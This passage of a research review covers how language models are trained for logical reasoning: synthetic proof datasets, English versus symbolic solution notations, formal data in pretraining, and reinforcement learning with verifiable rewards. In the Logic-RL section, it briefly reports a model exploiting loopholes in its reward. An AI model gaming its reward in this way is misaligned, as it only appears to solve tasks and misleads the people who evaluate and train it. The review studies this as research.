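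PARARULE-Plus is a poor comparison, though, because a model that learned its treatment of negation perfectly would reason worse by ordinary standards. As *PrologMCP* (2026) explains, a condition such as "if someone is not calm" holds in this corpus whenever the original facts don't list the person as calm, even if the rules prove that they are. Suppose that Ann is kind, that kind people are calm, and that people who are not calm are loud. The rules make Ann calm, but she also comes out loud, because the original facts don't list her as calm. If a question asks directly whether Ann is calm, the answer is still yes.

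Training on invented facts can also damage a model's knowledge of real ones. To limit this, Morishita and colleagues used a training method that penalises large changes from the model's original parameter values. Without it, the models lost some of their earlier ability.

All these improvements came from next-token prediction on better examples, which supports Morishita and colleagues' view that the main weakness is in ordinary text, not the loss function.

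### Random content or realistic content

Not everyone agrees that the problems should have random content. In *LogicTree*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also build proofs backwards from a conclusion, but they then have a language model invent a realistic situation that fits the logic, such as a vaccination campaign. In a web summary of the project, also titled *LogicTree*, Yang objects to examples like "unicorn wins lottery → moon turns to cheese", arguing that models memorise accidental connections between such statements.

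The researchers made 5,000 proofs of between 2 and 15 levels and wrote three situations for each. Removing inconsistent ones left nearly 14,000 examples. Training on these raised average accuracy on a group of reasoning tests by 9.4% over the original models, more than training on PARARULE or on Morishita and colleagues' 2024 corpus. When each proof had only one situation, the models overfitted, learning details of the examples that didn't apply elsewhere. Seeing the same proof in three situations presumably makes it clearer which parts belong to the logic.

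LogicTree's advantage over FLD may also come from training on another model's prose. A language model wrote LogicTree's explanations as well as its situations, while FLD's text comes from templates. A fair comparison would have the same language model reword both sets of proofs and change only whether the content made sense.

Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Logic*, compared content more directly by using the same logical templates throughout. Some problems used bare variables ("A is True"), and others used situations from 12 subject areas, such as health or technology. Models trained on the bare problems generalised less well than models trained on the realistic ones. This seems to contradict Morishita and colleagues' first principle, but bare letters differ from random sentences, which at least give a model practice in finding the logic in English. Neither study compared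 all three kinds of content.

### Words or symbols

If logic depends on form alone, models might learn it best from logical symbols. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training models on the same problems with solutions in different notations. They used 9,500 FLD problems of up to 15 steps and 3,200 three-step problems from PrOntoQA, Saparov and He's generator. The first set of solutions was in plain English. The second contained symbol definitions, a translation of the problem into formulas, and reasoning in those formulas. The third was the same but included only the facts that the proof needed. The fourth used formulas without defining the symbols first.

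The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. FOLIO is a set of human-written problems, and the Multi-LogiEval problems here need four or five reasoning steps. Neither set was in the training data.

| Training | FLD | PrOntoQA | Multi-LogiEval | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 64.6% | 40.5% | 54.7% |
| English solutions | 67.5% | 99.6% | 71.3% | 57.1% |
| Symbols, with definitions | 63.2% | 99.8% | 59.7% | 56.2% |
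| Symbols, needed facts only | 66.7% | 91.0% | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| Symbols, without definitions | 52.8% | 98.8% | 53.9% | 48.3% |

Fine-tuning on English solutions worked about as well as fine-tuning on symbolic ones, or better, on every test, and the difference was largest on Multi-LogiEval. Part of the gain there didn't require fine-tuning, because Llama scored 59.4% without it when the prompt included some solved examples. No symbolic style did meaningfully better than that, while the English style beat it by about 12 points.

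These results are some evidence against the view that models need symbols because natural language is too loose for logic. But they don't show that symbols teach logic badly. A model trained on symbols had to translate each problem before solving it, so a mistake in translation could produce a wrong answer even when the deduction was valid. Zhou and colleagues also point out that Llama had been trained on far more English than logical notation. A model trained on more formal notation might give a different result.

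The proofs themselves show a trade-off. Zhou and colleagues measured how often a proof's steps were all valid, all relevant (each conclusion was used in a later step), and all atomic (each step applied just one rule).

| Llama's training | All steps valid | All steps relevant | All steps atomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with solved examples in the prompt | 4.5% | 17.4% | 1.6% |
| English solutions | 40.9% | 8.5% | 13.0% |
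| Symbols, with definitions | 35.0% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

Training in English gave Llama slightly more fully valid proofs than training on symbols did, but its proofs more often included steps that didn't help reach the conclusion or combined several inferences into one step. The symbolic proofs were tidier and so easier to check. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct also wrote tidier proofs after training on symbols, and more of them were fully valid (35.3%, against 27.6% for English). Neither notation is therefore clearly better for validity.

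The low relevance figures are consistent with Saparov and He's finding that models take valid steps that don't help. Fine-tuning on correct proofs made Llama's steps much more reliable but did not teach it which steps to take.

The percentages probably understate how good the proofs were. A language model judged whether each step was valid, and it agreed with people about 98% of the time. If all its mistakes were valid steps marked invalid, it would reject about a quarter of flawless 15-step proofs. By this measure, only 7.6% of GPT-4o's proofs and 13.1% of DeepSeek-R1's were fully valid, although R1 got most answers right. Neither model was trained in the required format, so their scores may partly reflect unfamiliarity with it.

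### How far the training carries over

After training in English, Llama's accuracy on FLD problems of 16 to 19 steps was only about 10% lower than on problems of 12 to 15 steps, even though it had never trained on problems longer than 15 steps. Zhou and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that some of the success on shorter problems came from pattern matching. The decline could also come from errors accumulating over more steps, as with the long sums in Laber and colleagues' test.

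They also looked for shortcuts inside the models. A model that guesses the answer from a cue, as BERT did, might do so before working through the proof. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the final answer from the model's internal state after each step. Fine-tuning hardly changed how early the classifiers could do this. It did make the possible next steps easier to identify from Llama's internal state, raising that score from 32.0% to 51.5%, but Qwen's score barely changed. Encouragingly, this suggests that the training mostly improved how the models write steps, though a simple classifier can miss a lot.

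The FOLIO results are less encouraging. Training on English solutions raised Llama's score by 2.4 points, which is five problems out of 203 and could easily be chance. Llama's best score, 61.7%, came from LogiPT, an earlier method that trains models to imitate a solver's reasoning, but that is only 14 more problems than the untrained model solved. What Llama learned carried over well to longer chains and new combinations of rules, but hardly at all to arguments that people had put into their own words. RuleTaker had the same difficulty with paraphrases, and training on more varied wording largely fixed it. Morishita and colleagues' bigger gains, from a corpus with far more varied language, also suggest that varied wording helps.

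Neither Morishita and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues repeated the test BERT failed, in which a model is trained on rule-first problems and tested on answer-first ones. BERT scored 57.3% on the six-step problems. The same test could be run on a model trained on written solutions to the rule-first problems. If that model wrote out its steps and stayed near 95%, it would be fair to say that worked deductions had taught it the rules. If its accuracy fell as BERT's did, that would mean it had learned surface cues in the proofs instead.

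## Does putting formal data into pretraining help?

Developers can also use formal data before fine-tuning, by mixing it into the pretraining corpus or by training on it before any text. Several groups have found that a small amount helps models learn language faster. A study from October 2026 found no such benefit over training on ordinary text with the same amount of computation, and it traced one earlier gain to a poor choice of starting values. Hardly any of these experiments tested deduction, so they are better evidence about learning language than about learning logic.

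### Code in the corpus

Developers have used computer code in pretraining for longer than any other formal data. Code has strict syntax, and every step of a program has an exact result. Training on code that people wrote still counts as text-only.

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, compared models with 470 million parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens. One was trained only on text without code. Another was trained on code for the first 200 billion tokens, then on a mix that was about 90% text. The second model scored 8.8% higher on a group of reasoning tests, a relative gain that would raise a score of 40% to 43.5%. Models with 2.8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The tests included answering questions, completing sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to, so "reasoning" here covers much more than logic.

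Despite this gain, the model that started with code scored about 14% lower than the text-only model on factual knowledge. When Aryabumi and colleagues trained on a single mixture throughout, the best reasoning score came with 25% code, but it was only 3.4% higher than with no code. Training only on code lowered the reasoning score by 18.3%.

One of their ingredients was not text-only. They replaced a tenth of the tokens in an all-code corpus with machine-written Python problems that had passed formal verification, and the reasoning score rose by 9%. The checked answers may explain the gain, but the new problems also differed from ordinary web code in other ways, and the dataset is proprietary.

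More training data often helps whatever it contains, so Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tested the effect of code in two ways, using models with 374 million parameters. In the first, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced up to 90% of the text with code. In the second, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens of text and some on as many as 132 billion tokens of code as well. They also trained models on equally large amounts of text alone, and trained five models for each mixture.

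In both versions, training on more code improved arithmetic and the translation of sentences into logical formulas. It lowered scores on general knowledge, on turning active sentences into passive ones, and on a test called Fantasy Reasoning. One question in that test asks whether the devil controls the soul of someone who sold it to him, if the post office lost the package. To answer, the model has to reason from the premises even when they are absurd, which is close to what logic requires. Across a large set of other tasks, more code made the results more varied and raised the best ones, but did not significantly change the average.

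### Brackets before text

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) briefly trained models on meaningless strings of brackets, a stage called pre-pretraining, before starting on ordinary text. In the simpler bracket languages, each pair sits inside another, as in "([{}])". In the most successful one, Shuffle Dyck, pairs can cross, as in "([{])}", but every bracket that opens must still close. To predict which closing brackets are possible, a model has to keep track of all the brackets still open.

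Grammar has similar long-distance links, for example between a subject and a verb several words later. Hu and colleagues expected a formal language to help if it had such links and a transformer could learn its rule well enough to handle strings longer than those in training. Shuffle Dyck meets both conditions. A language that repeats each string ("123123") meets neither, and it didn't help.

The smaller model had 160 million parameters and was trained on 665 million tokens of web text. Training it first on about 30 million tokens of Shuffle Dyck lowered its final loss more than adding the same amount of text. Starting with random strings raised the loss, so the benefit depended on what the model trained on first. Strings that matched the frequencies of single brackets, pairs and triples without following the language's rule helped less than Shuffle Dyck itself. Too much Shuffle Dyck also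 did harm, and 30 million tokens was the best amount tested.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a model of 1 billion parameters. Adding brackets cut the training needed to reach the same final loss from 1.63 billion tokens to 1.10 billion, including the 30 million tokens of brackets, a saving of 33%. Each bracket token therefore replaced about 17 tokens of text. The model also became better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences and at predicting the second copy of a repeated list, but the researchers did not test logic.

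### Cellular automata and simple procedures

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, replaced the brackets with patterns generated by cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that each hold a symbol. At every step, the same rule gives each cell a new symbol that depends on its neighbours. Here the rule is a small neural network with random parameters. The language model reads a sequence of grids and can predict the next one by working out the rule from the earlier ones.

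In models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters, 164 million tokens of this data improved predictions of ordinary text by up to 6%, and training reached the same quality up to 1.6 times as fast. The formal data worked better than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of good text.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, first trained small models, of about 124 million parameters, on still simpler procedures, such as sorting a list, removing its duplicates ("1 2 2" becomes "1 2") or merging two lists. They then trained the models on 655 million tokens of web text, 1 billion tokens of code or 1.6 billion tokens of mathematics. Starting with 2.1 million procedural tokens, 0.1% to 0.3% of each corpus, clearly improved the results. Models with this warm-up could reach the same loss as models without it using only 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics,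 though the saving in mathematics took more procedural data (about 0.65% of the corpus). Gains also appeared in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

On web text, each procedural token replaced about 140 ordinary ones. Sorted lists contain no information about English, so the benefit must come from how the warm-up sets the network's parameters.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the warm-up helps only by changing the size of the parameters. They shuffled the trained parameters within each layer, which kept their sizes but destroyed their arrangement, and most of the benefit disappeared. It also disappeared when they shuffled the training sequences. But they did these tests mainly on tiny networks that learned tasks such as sorting or finding a value in a list. The arrangement of the parameters matters for those tasks, but it may not explain the savings on web text.

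### Logic mixed with text

Brackets and automata follow rules, but not rules of inference. Lacombe and colleagues used solver-checked problems in logic, planning and related fields, and mixed them with text instead of training on them first. They trained a model with 56 million parameters on 0.5 billion tokens of text, plus up to 0.5 billion tokens of these problems. They wanted to teach such skills early, citing evidence that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often amplifies abilities a model already has.

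The extra problems lowered the loss on answers in PlatinumBench, a set of 15 tasks that includes mathematics, logic and reading tables. They also slightly lowered the loss on ordinary text. The best mixture added one symbolic token for every two text tokens.

The researchers measured loss because such small models have trouble following instructions and rarely get meaningful accuracy scores. A lower loss means the right answer has become more probable, but a wrong one might still be more likely. If the probability of the right answer rose from 1% to 2%, for example, the loss would fall by 0.69, but the model would still nearly always be wrong.

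The best mixture also gave the model 50% more training than text alone. Lacombe and colleagues point out that generating the problems takes very little computation, but training on them takes as much as training on text. They did not train another model on 0.25 billion extra tokens of text, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the logic and how much from longer training.

### Logic before text

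Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a model on formal proofs first and then on much more text. They collected 247 inference patterns: 49 from the logic of "and", "or" and "if", 77 from syllogisms and similar arguments, and 121 from first-order logic. A program combines these into proofs, working backwards from the conclusion as the generators for fine-tuning do. The model receives the premises, the steps so far and the goal, all in symbols, and predicts the next step.

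The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of proofs. They then kept its main layers, replaced the parts specific to the logical symbols, and trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For comparison, they trained other models on text alone, or on text after a similar amount of brackets or list procedures.

| First stage | Average on 17 elementary tasks | Perplexity on new text |
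|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 11.183 |
| List procedures | 76.8% | 11.088 |
| Brackets | 80.3% | 11.074 |
| Proofs | 87.4% | 11.074 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The model that started with proofs had about 1% lower perplexity than the one trained on text alone, which means its loss was about 0.01 lower.

Its ten-point lead on the elementary tasks is much more impressive, and extra computation can hardly explain it, because the proofs added only about 2.5% more tokens. But these tasks mainly test language skills, such as changing strings of letters, forming words and understanding a passage. Cheng and colleagues did not test reasoning in natural language. Proofs may therefore help a model learn to handle words, but this experiment does not show whether they improve its reasoning.

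The lead is also less certain than it looks. Each result comes from a single training run. The researchers kept only tasks on which at least one model with a formal first stage had reached 80%, so they would have dropped any task that only the text-only model had mastered. They also report that the model trained on proofs needed 36 billion fewer text tokens to average 80% than the text-only model, but the text-only model finished at 77.3%. Either it passed 80% and fell back, which would mean that the scores fluctuate by several points, or it never reached 80%, and 36 billion is only a minimum for the difference.

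### The same computation spent on text

*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) gave every method the same total number of arithmetic operations, so that, for example, using 5% of them to train on brackets left 95% for text. It tested brackets, cellular automata, code and an invented language in which the model must look up the value assigned to a name.

The first comparison limited the available text to 100 million tokens. Training on the same text again lowered the loss more than training on any of the synthetic data did, even though formal data should help most when text is scarce, since running out of text is the main argument for synthetic data.

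In the second comparison, text was plentiful. The researchers used three budgets and chose the best model size for each method separately, between 179 million and 561 million parameters. None of the formal data significantly lowered the loss on text. They also trained a model with 881 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. Using brackets or automata for 1% of these tokens improved neither the loss nor the average score on 22 benchmarks.

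Some benchmark results at the smallest budgets were exceptions. When text was plentiful, for instance, a first stage of code raised the average score from 0.088 to 0.104, and the invented language raised it to as much as 0.108. But a first stage of text from another web corpus raised it to 0.106, so formal structure probably did not cause these gains.

Stern and colleagues also question the control used in earlier studies. Researchers trained the control model on ordinary text in a separate warm-up stage, then reset the optimizer, which decides how to adjust the model's parameters. Stern and colleagues found that this reset made the control worse. A warm-up on text may therefore have looked less useful than it is, which weakens the claim that a formal token is more useful than a text token. The finding doesn't affect comparisons with models that had no warm-up.

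### Starting values

A network's parameters start as random numbers, and the size of those numbers affects how well the network learns. Stern and colleagues repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, training a 400-million-parameter model on about 9 billion tokens of text. With the original settings, the automata lowered perplexity by 5.4%, confirming the earlier result.

The network represents tokens with random numbers at the start of training. They then reduced the standard deviation of these numbers from 1 to 0.02, which improved the model without automata by 9.0% and left no measurable difference between the two models. The warm-up had apparently helped the network recover from poor initial values, so choosing better values could provide the same benefit.

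This explanation is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding that the arrangement of the parameters matters. A warm-up can create a useful arrangement that ordinary training would also reach from a better starting point. But Stern and colleagues did not tune the amount of automata data under the new settings, so a small advantage might remain.

They did find an advantage when text was very scarce and the formal data was added to it. With 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, brackets and automata improved a model of 336 million parameters, even when compared with the best starting values. The advantage had gone by 1 billion tokens, and a base model in 2026 may be trained on trillions. Plausibly, a model learns something useful from formal data that it would also learn from enough text.

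### Larger models

A month earlier, a different group, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They first trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on synthetic data for 500 steps, about 1% of the longest run. They then trained the models on four text corpora, using 21 billion tokens for most models and up to 100 billion for one size.

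The researchers averaged scores on ten benchmarks that test reading, science, common sense and predicting the last word of a passage. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with models that had no warm-up.

| Parameters | After brackets | After the same number of steps on text |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| 1 billion | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| 3 billion | +1.3 | +0.2 |

At 7 billion parameters, where resources allowed only one corpus, the average gain was 0.6 points. In one of the longer runs at 3 billion parameters, the model that started with brackets scored 62.3% after 63 billion tokens, while the model without them scored 62.0% after 84 billion. The difference of 21 billion tokens is far more than the warm-up used, so the warm-up's extra computation cannot explain the result.

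Training on brackets improved predictions of a repeated list in all 12 combinations of the four corpora and three smaller model sizes. Contrary to Hu and colleagues' results, it had no consistent effect on judging whether sentences are grammatical, so better grammar does not explain the gains. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a model trained on brackets learns to find information from earlier in a passage. Training on cellular automata, which have no nested structure, raised benchmark scores by about as much, which supports this explanation.

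Finding an earlier statement is useful in logic too, because a proof may depend on premises far back in the text. But a model also has to choose the right premises and draw a valid conclusion from them, and the benchmarks did not test either ability.

Training on one of the synthetic tasks, removing duplicates from lists, lowered the average score by 7.2 points, although Jiang and colleagues had found the same task helpful. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model can remove duplicates by remembering which symbols it has seen, without finding their positions. This doesn't explain why the task helped in the earlier experiments.

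The amount of formal data may be a better explanation. Jiang and colleagues got their benefit from a few million tokens, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues used roughly a billion. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, even brackets were harmful in large amounts. *Logic Before Language* used 2.5 billion tokens of list procedures, which barely changed scores on the elementary tasks. Varying the amount in one of the larger models could test this explanation.

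### Which results conflict

Many of the results answer different questions, as this summary of the main studies shows.

| Study | Largest model | Formal tokens | Text tokens | How the formal data entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 30 million | 1.6 billion | First |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Mostly 2 to 20 million | Up to 10.5 billion | First |
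| Lacombe and colleagues | 68 million | Up to 0.5 billion | 0.5 billion | Mixed in |
| Cheng and colleagues | 254 million | 2.5 billion | 100 billion | First |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 7 billion | About 1 billion | Up to 100 billion | First |
| Stern and colleagues | 881 million | Up to 10% of computation | Up to 50 billion | Mostly first |

Lacombe and colleagues asked whether adding formal data is better than adding no data, while Stern and colleagues asked whether it is better than adding more text. Both results could be right, since formal data may help, but no more than additional text would.

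The savings that Hu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues report can't be dismissed this way, because their models used fewer tokens in total. But the size of these savings is misleading. Loss falls slowly late in training, so even a small improvement in loss is equivalent to a large amount of text. Stern and colleagues estimate that the brackets that saved Hu and colleagues' larger model a third of its tokens lowered its final loss by only about 0.6%. A modest change in the starting values could produce or remove an improvement of that size.

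Yamaguchi and colleagues found a consistent gain on benchmarks and Stern and colleagues did not, even though their experiments overlap in model size and amount of text. The choice of corpus may partly explain the difference. On Olmo 3's corpus, brackets lowered the average score by 0.5 points at 1 billion parameters and made no difference at 3 billion, and Yamaguchi and colleagues could not explain why. They also ran most of their experiments only once.

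The choice of starting values could also explain the gain of about 1.3 points, because Yamaguchi and colleagues used one scheme throughout. They could repeat their experiment at 3 billion parameters with several schemes and pick the best one separately for the models with and without brackets. If the gain remained, it would be hard to attribute to a weak baseline. Until then, Stern and colleagues have the stronger evidence on loss because they tuned both sides of the comparison, though they have no results above 1 billion parameters.

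### Forgetting and mixing

A model may not retain what it learns first. In another experiment, Stern and colleagues used a shared vocabulary for text and formal data to keep testing their models' formal skill. The models became worse at predicting brackets and automata as soon as training on text began. The same happened with code, even though it shares many words with ordinary text.

When the researchers instead put the same data into every batch, at 5% of the total, the models kept the skill and continued to improve. Mixing did not significantly improve the models' predictions of ordinary text, but the researchers had not tuned these runs, so a small benefit is possible.

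A model can lose a skill but keep something it learned while acquiring it. Hu and colleagues identified the half of their model's attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After training on text, the model performed much better with only these heads than with a random half. Cheng and colleagues found that, after 100 billion tokens of text, their model's internal states still varied along fewer directions because of its earlier training on proofs. Deleting parameters also harmed that model's performance less. With a third of them removed, it did about as well on the elementary tasks as the complete model trained only on text.

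These lasting effects may be enough if the aim is to learn language faster, but teaching logic also requires the model to keep the ability to draw valid conclusions. Cheng and colleagues discarded the parts of the model that read logical symbols, so they could not directly test whether it could still continue a proof after learning English, and the answer remains unknown.

Mixing formal problems into the text, or adding them near the end of training, seems more promising for teaching logic than putting them first. Morishita and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on proofs and saw large gains on logic tests. But this conclusion rests on comparing different experiments. No one has trained versions of the same model on the same proofs, placed at the beginning, throughout or at the end of training, and then tested their logic.

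### Language loss and logical reasoning

Loss on ordinary text is also a poor measure of logic. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a valid inference, and that formal training raises the model's probability for the right token in those places from 0.5 to 0.9. This would be a great improvement in logic. It would lower the average loss by

0.001 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.0006,

which is about a seventeenth of the small difference between Cheng and colleagues' models with and without proofs. An experiment could easily miss it.

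Stern and colleagues find no improvement in loss, but formal data could still have improved logical reasoning. Lower loss in the other studies is equally weak evidence that reasoning improved, because a model can reduce its loss by learning spelling, facts or how to find a name from earlier in the text. In *Logic Before Language*, the models trained first on proofs and those trained first on brackets had the same perplexity but differed by seven points on the elementary tasks. Part of that difference may be noise, but average loss can hide differences in particular skills.

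General benchmarks are not much better for this purpose. A score that combines science questions with common sense and reading may rise because the model finds information more easily, as Yamaguchi and colleagues believe. Stern and colleagues included some symbolic reasoning in their benchmarks, but their formal data, an invented language and brackets, contained no rules of deduction, and they did not test proofs as training data. Their negative results therefore apply most directly to the idea that abstract patterns in general help a model learn text.

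The only direct evidence that teaching logic during pretraining helps comes from Lacombe and colleagues, whose models had fewer than 100 million parameters and received extra training. The case for formal data is stronger in fine-tuning, where researchers have at least measured how often models reach the right conclusion.

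## Does reinforcement learning with checked answers add reasoning or bring out what text taught?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt. Much of that improvement seems to come from more reliable use of abilities the base model already had. In controlled experiments, however, RLVR has taught models to combine familiar steps into solutions they almost never wrote before. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, code and invented tasks, so it applies only indirectly to logic.

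### How the training works

For each problem, the model writes several solutions, often eight, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then updates the parameters to make the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The updated model writes the next set of solutions, so it learns from its own recent attempts.

A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each solution with the others for the same problem. It gives solution i an advantage of

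Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is the solution's reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. The update raises or lowers the probability of every token in a solution according to that solution's advantage.

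If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problem. GRPO therefore helps least with problems the model can't yet solve.

Unlike the next-token loss, the reward does not favor a phrase for being common. A familiar fallacy is rewarded only when it happens to lead to the right answer. Probable text still has some influence, since o1 did better when the correct answer was a likely one.

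GRPO also trains on wrong solutions. In rejection fine-tuning, a simpler method, developers keep only the right solutions and train the model to predict their tokens. Suppose four of eight solutions are right, and an invalid step appears in two of the right ones and three of the wrong ones. Rejection fine-tuning teaches the model to write that step because half of its examples contain it, whereas GRPO makes the step less likely because it is more common in the wrong solutions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found this difference in practice. Rejection fine-tuning improved their model quickly and then stalled, with many invalid steps, while GRPO improved it more slowly but for longer.

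### DeepSeek-R1 and Logic-RL

DeepSeek-R1 made RLVR widely known in 2025. Its developers also applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on example answers, which is a cleaner test of what the rewards do than R1's mix of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The model's chains of thought came to include backtracking, in which it abandons one approach and tries another. Many people took this as a sign that the training had created a new way of reasoning, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite several studies that trace such behaviour to the base models.

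*Logic-RL* (2025) applied this kind of training to logic, using generated puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave. Both halves of his "if and only if" statement would then be false, making the whole statement true, but a knave can't say anything true. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

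Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so answers are easy to check. The researchers rewarded the answer and the format but not the deduction itself, and they kept revising the reward as they noticed the model exploiting loopholes. Two islanders can be knights or knaves in only four combinations, so a model that guesses at random still earns the answer reward a quarter of the time.

### Many attempts at the same problem

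Researchers often measure a model's hidden ability by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a test has two problems and a base model solves each of them 5% of the time. After RLVR, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its average pass@100 falls from 99% to 50%.

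Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 with versions trained with RLVR on mathematics. The trained versions did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell steadily.

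On a set of difficult competition problems, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that the base model sets an upper limit on what current RLVR can achieve.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this conclusion on a smaller scale. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, and about 24% of its single attempts succeeded, so the training had not needed to teach it anything new about these problems. Much of the apparent gain in the study came from learning to present answers in the required format. Longer training improved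 more than format. In one run that seemed to have stopped improving, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% on a measure lenient about format.

Yue and colleagues found a different result for distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. A Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Distillation normally uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so that loss did not prevent the small model from learning new ways to solve problems. However, R1 had learned to write those solutions partly through rewards based on checked answers, so they were not ordinary text.

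### Lucky guesses

A high pass@k can come from guessing. Answers in the AIME, a competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Models guess better than this because they can rule out many numbers that are plainly the wrong size.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. On this measure, RLVR improved results at every value of k, the number of attempts per problem. This suggests that the base models' success at large k comes partly from guessing.

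Guessing can't explain all of the base models' correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the set of tests that each solution must pass.

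Pass@k is almost useless for most logic tests. If the possible answers are "true", "false" and "unknown", ten random guesses will include the right one about 98% of the time. A fair comparison on logic would have to check the proofs, which these studies did not do.

### Problems gained and lost

A falling pass@k doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new, because gains on some problems may be smaller than losses on others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems while training a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, mostly early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

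Their explanation starts from the formula for pass@k. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still makes the model favour the solutions it writes most often and drop the rarer ones. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

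When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The model could learn from these problems because wrong answers received a reward of −1 and the researchers did not subtract the group's average, so it still learned what to avoid when all eight attempts failed. They then designed a method that concentrates training on such problems.

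| Benchmark | Base model, pass@256 | Standard GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the new method's ten-point gain over the base model is three problems. On two other benchmarks, its pass@256 was within 0.2 points of the base model's. The method clearly prevents most of the losses, but there is only weak evidence that it lets the model solve problems the base model can't.

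Some of the problems that became solvable may have been solvable before, but only rarely. A model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts about 46% of the time. Chen and colleagues examined this sampling noise separately, but no finite number of failures can show that a solution was impossible.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the problems a model can no longer solve after training will mainly be ones the base model solves only occasionally. Training may settle on a wrong approach to such a problem before the model happens to write a right one. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues more broadly that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k.

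Reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves when it is combined with outside help. Cai and colleagues gave models 20 worked solutions from a stronger teacher in each of three rounds, for problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts. They followed each round with reinforcement learning on problems chosen for their difficulty. Across five models, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions probably supplied methods that the models would not have found alone. But Cai and colleagues also changed the order and choice of problems, so the solutions may not account for the whole gain.

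### Choosing between known methods

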